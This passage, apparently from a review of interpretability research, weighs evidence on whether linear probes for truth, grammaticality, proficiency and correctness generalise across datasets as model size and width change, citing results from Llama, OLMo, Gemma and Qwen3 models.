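These results conflict less than they seem to, because most of the failures come from studies that changed the task and hardly varied model size. Azizian and colleagues compared three models of broadly similar size, and the reasoning study used only one model. The improvements with size come mainly from tests that kept the task fixed and changed the wording, the facts or the kind of error. In one such test, the error of Wu and Wei's truth probes on relations absent from training fell as model size increased in all five model families.

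How strongly a failure to carry over counts as evidence about the model also depends on the concept. Whether a city is in a country, or whether a verb agrees with its subject, has a definite answer that stays the same across datasets. Proficiency combines vocabulary, grammar and style, which examiners may weigh differently, so a failure is weaker evidence because the labels may not mean the same thing in both datasets. Correctness is an intermediate case. It has a clear definition, but a model may check a remembered fact and a three-step calculation in different ways, with no single direction for both.

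Of the positive results, the grammar study has the best controls against superficial cues and covers the widest range of model sizes. It supports the claim that in larger models, a single direction distinguishes grammatical from ungrammatical English across more kinds of error. The evidence that carry-over improves with size is weaker for truth. Bao and colleagues set a low pass mark and read each model at only one layer, and the later results from Gemma-2-2B show that a small model can handle negation if the researcher probes the right part of it.

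Width poorly explains the differences in carry-over. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B have the same width but behaved differently on negation. OLMo-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, also equal in width, behaved differently when the language changed. In the Qwen3 embedding models, a fourfold increase in width barely changed how well most probes worked on a new collection of essays.
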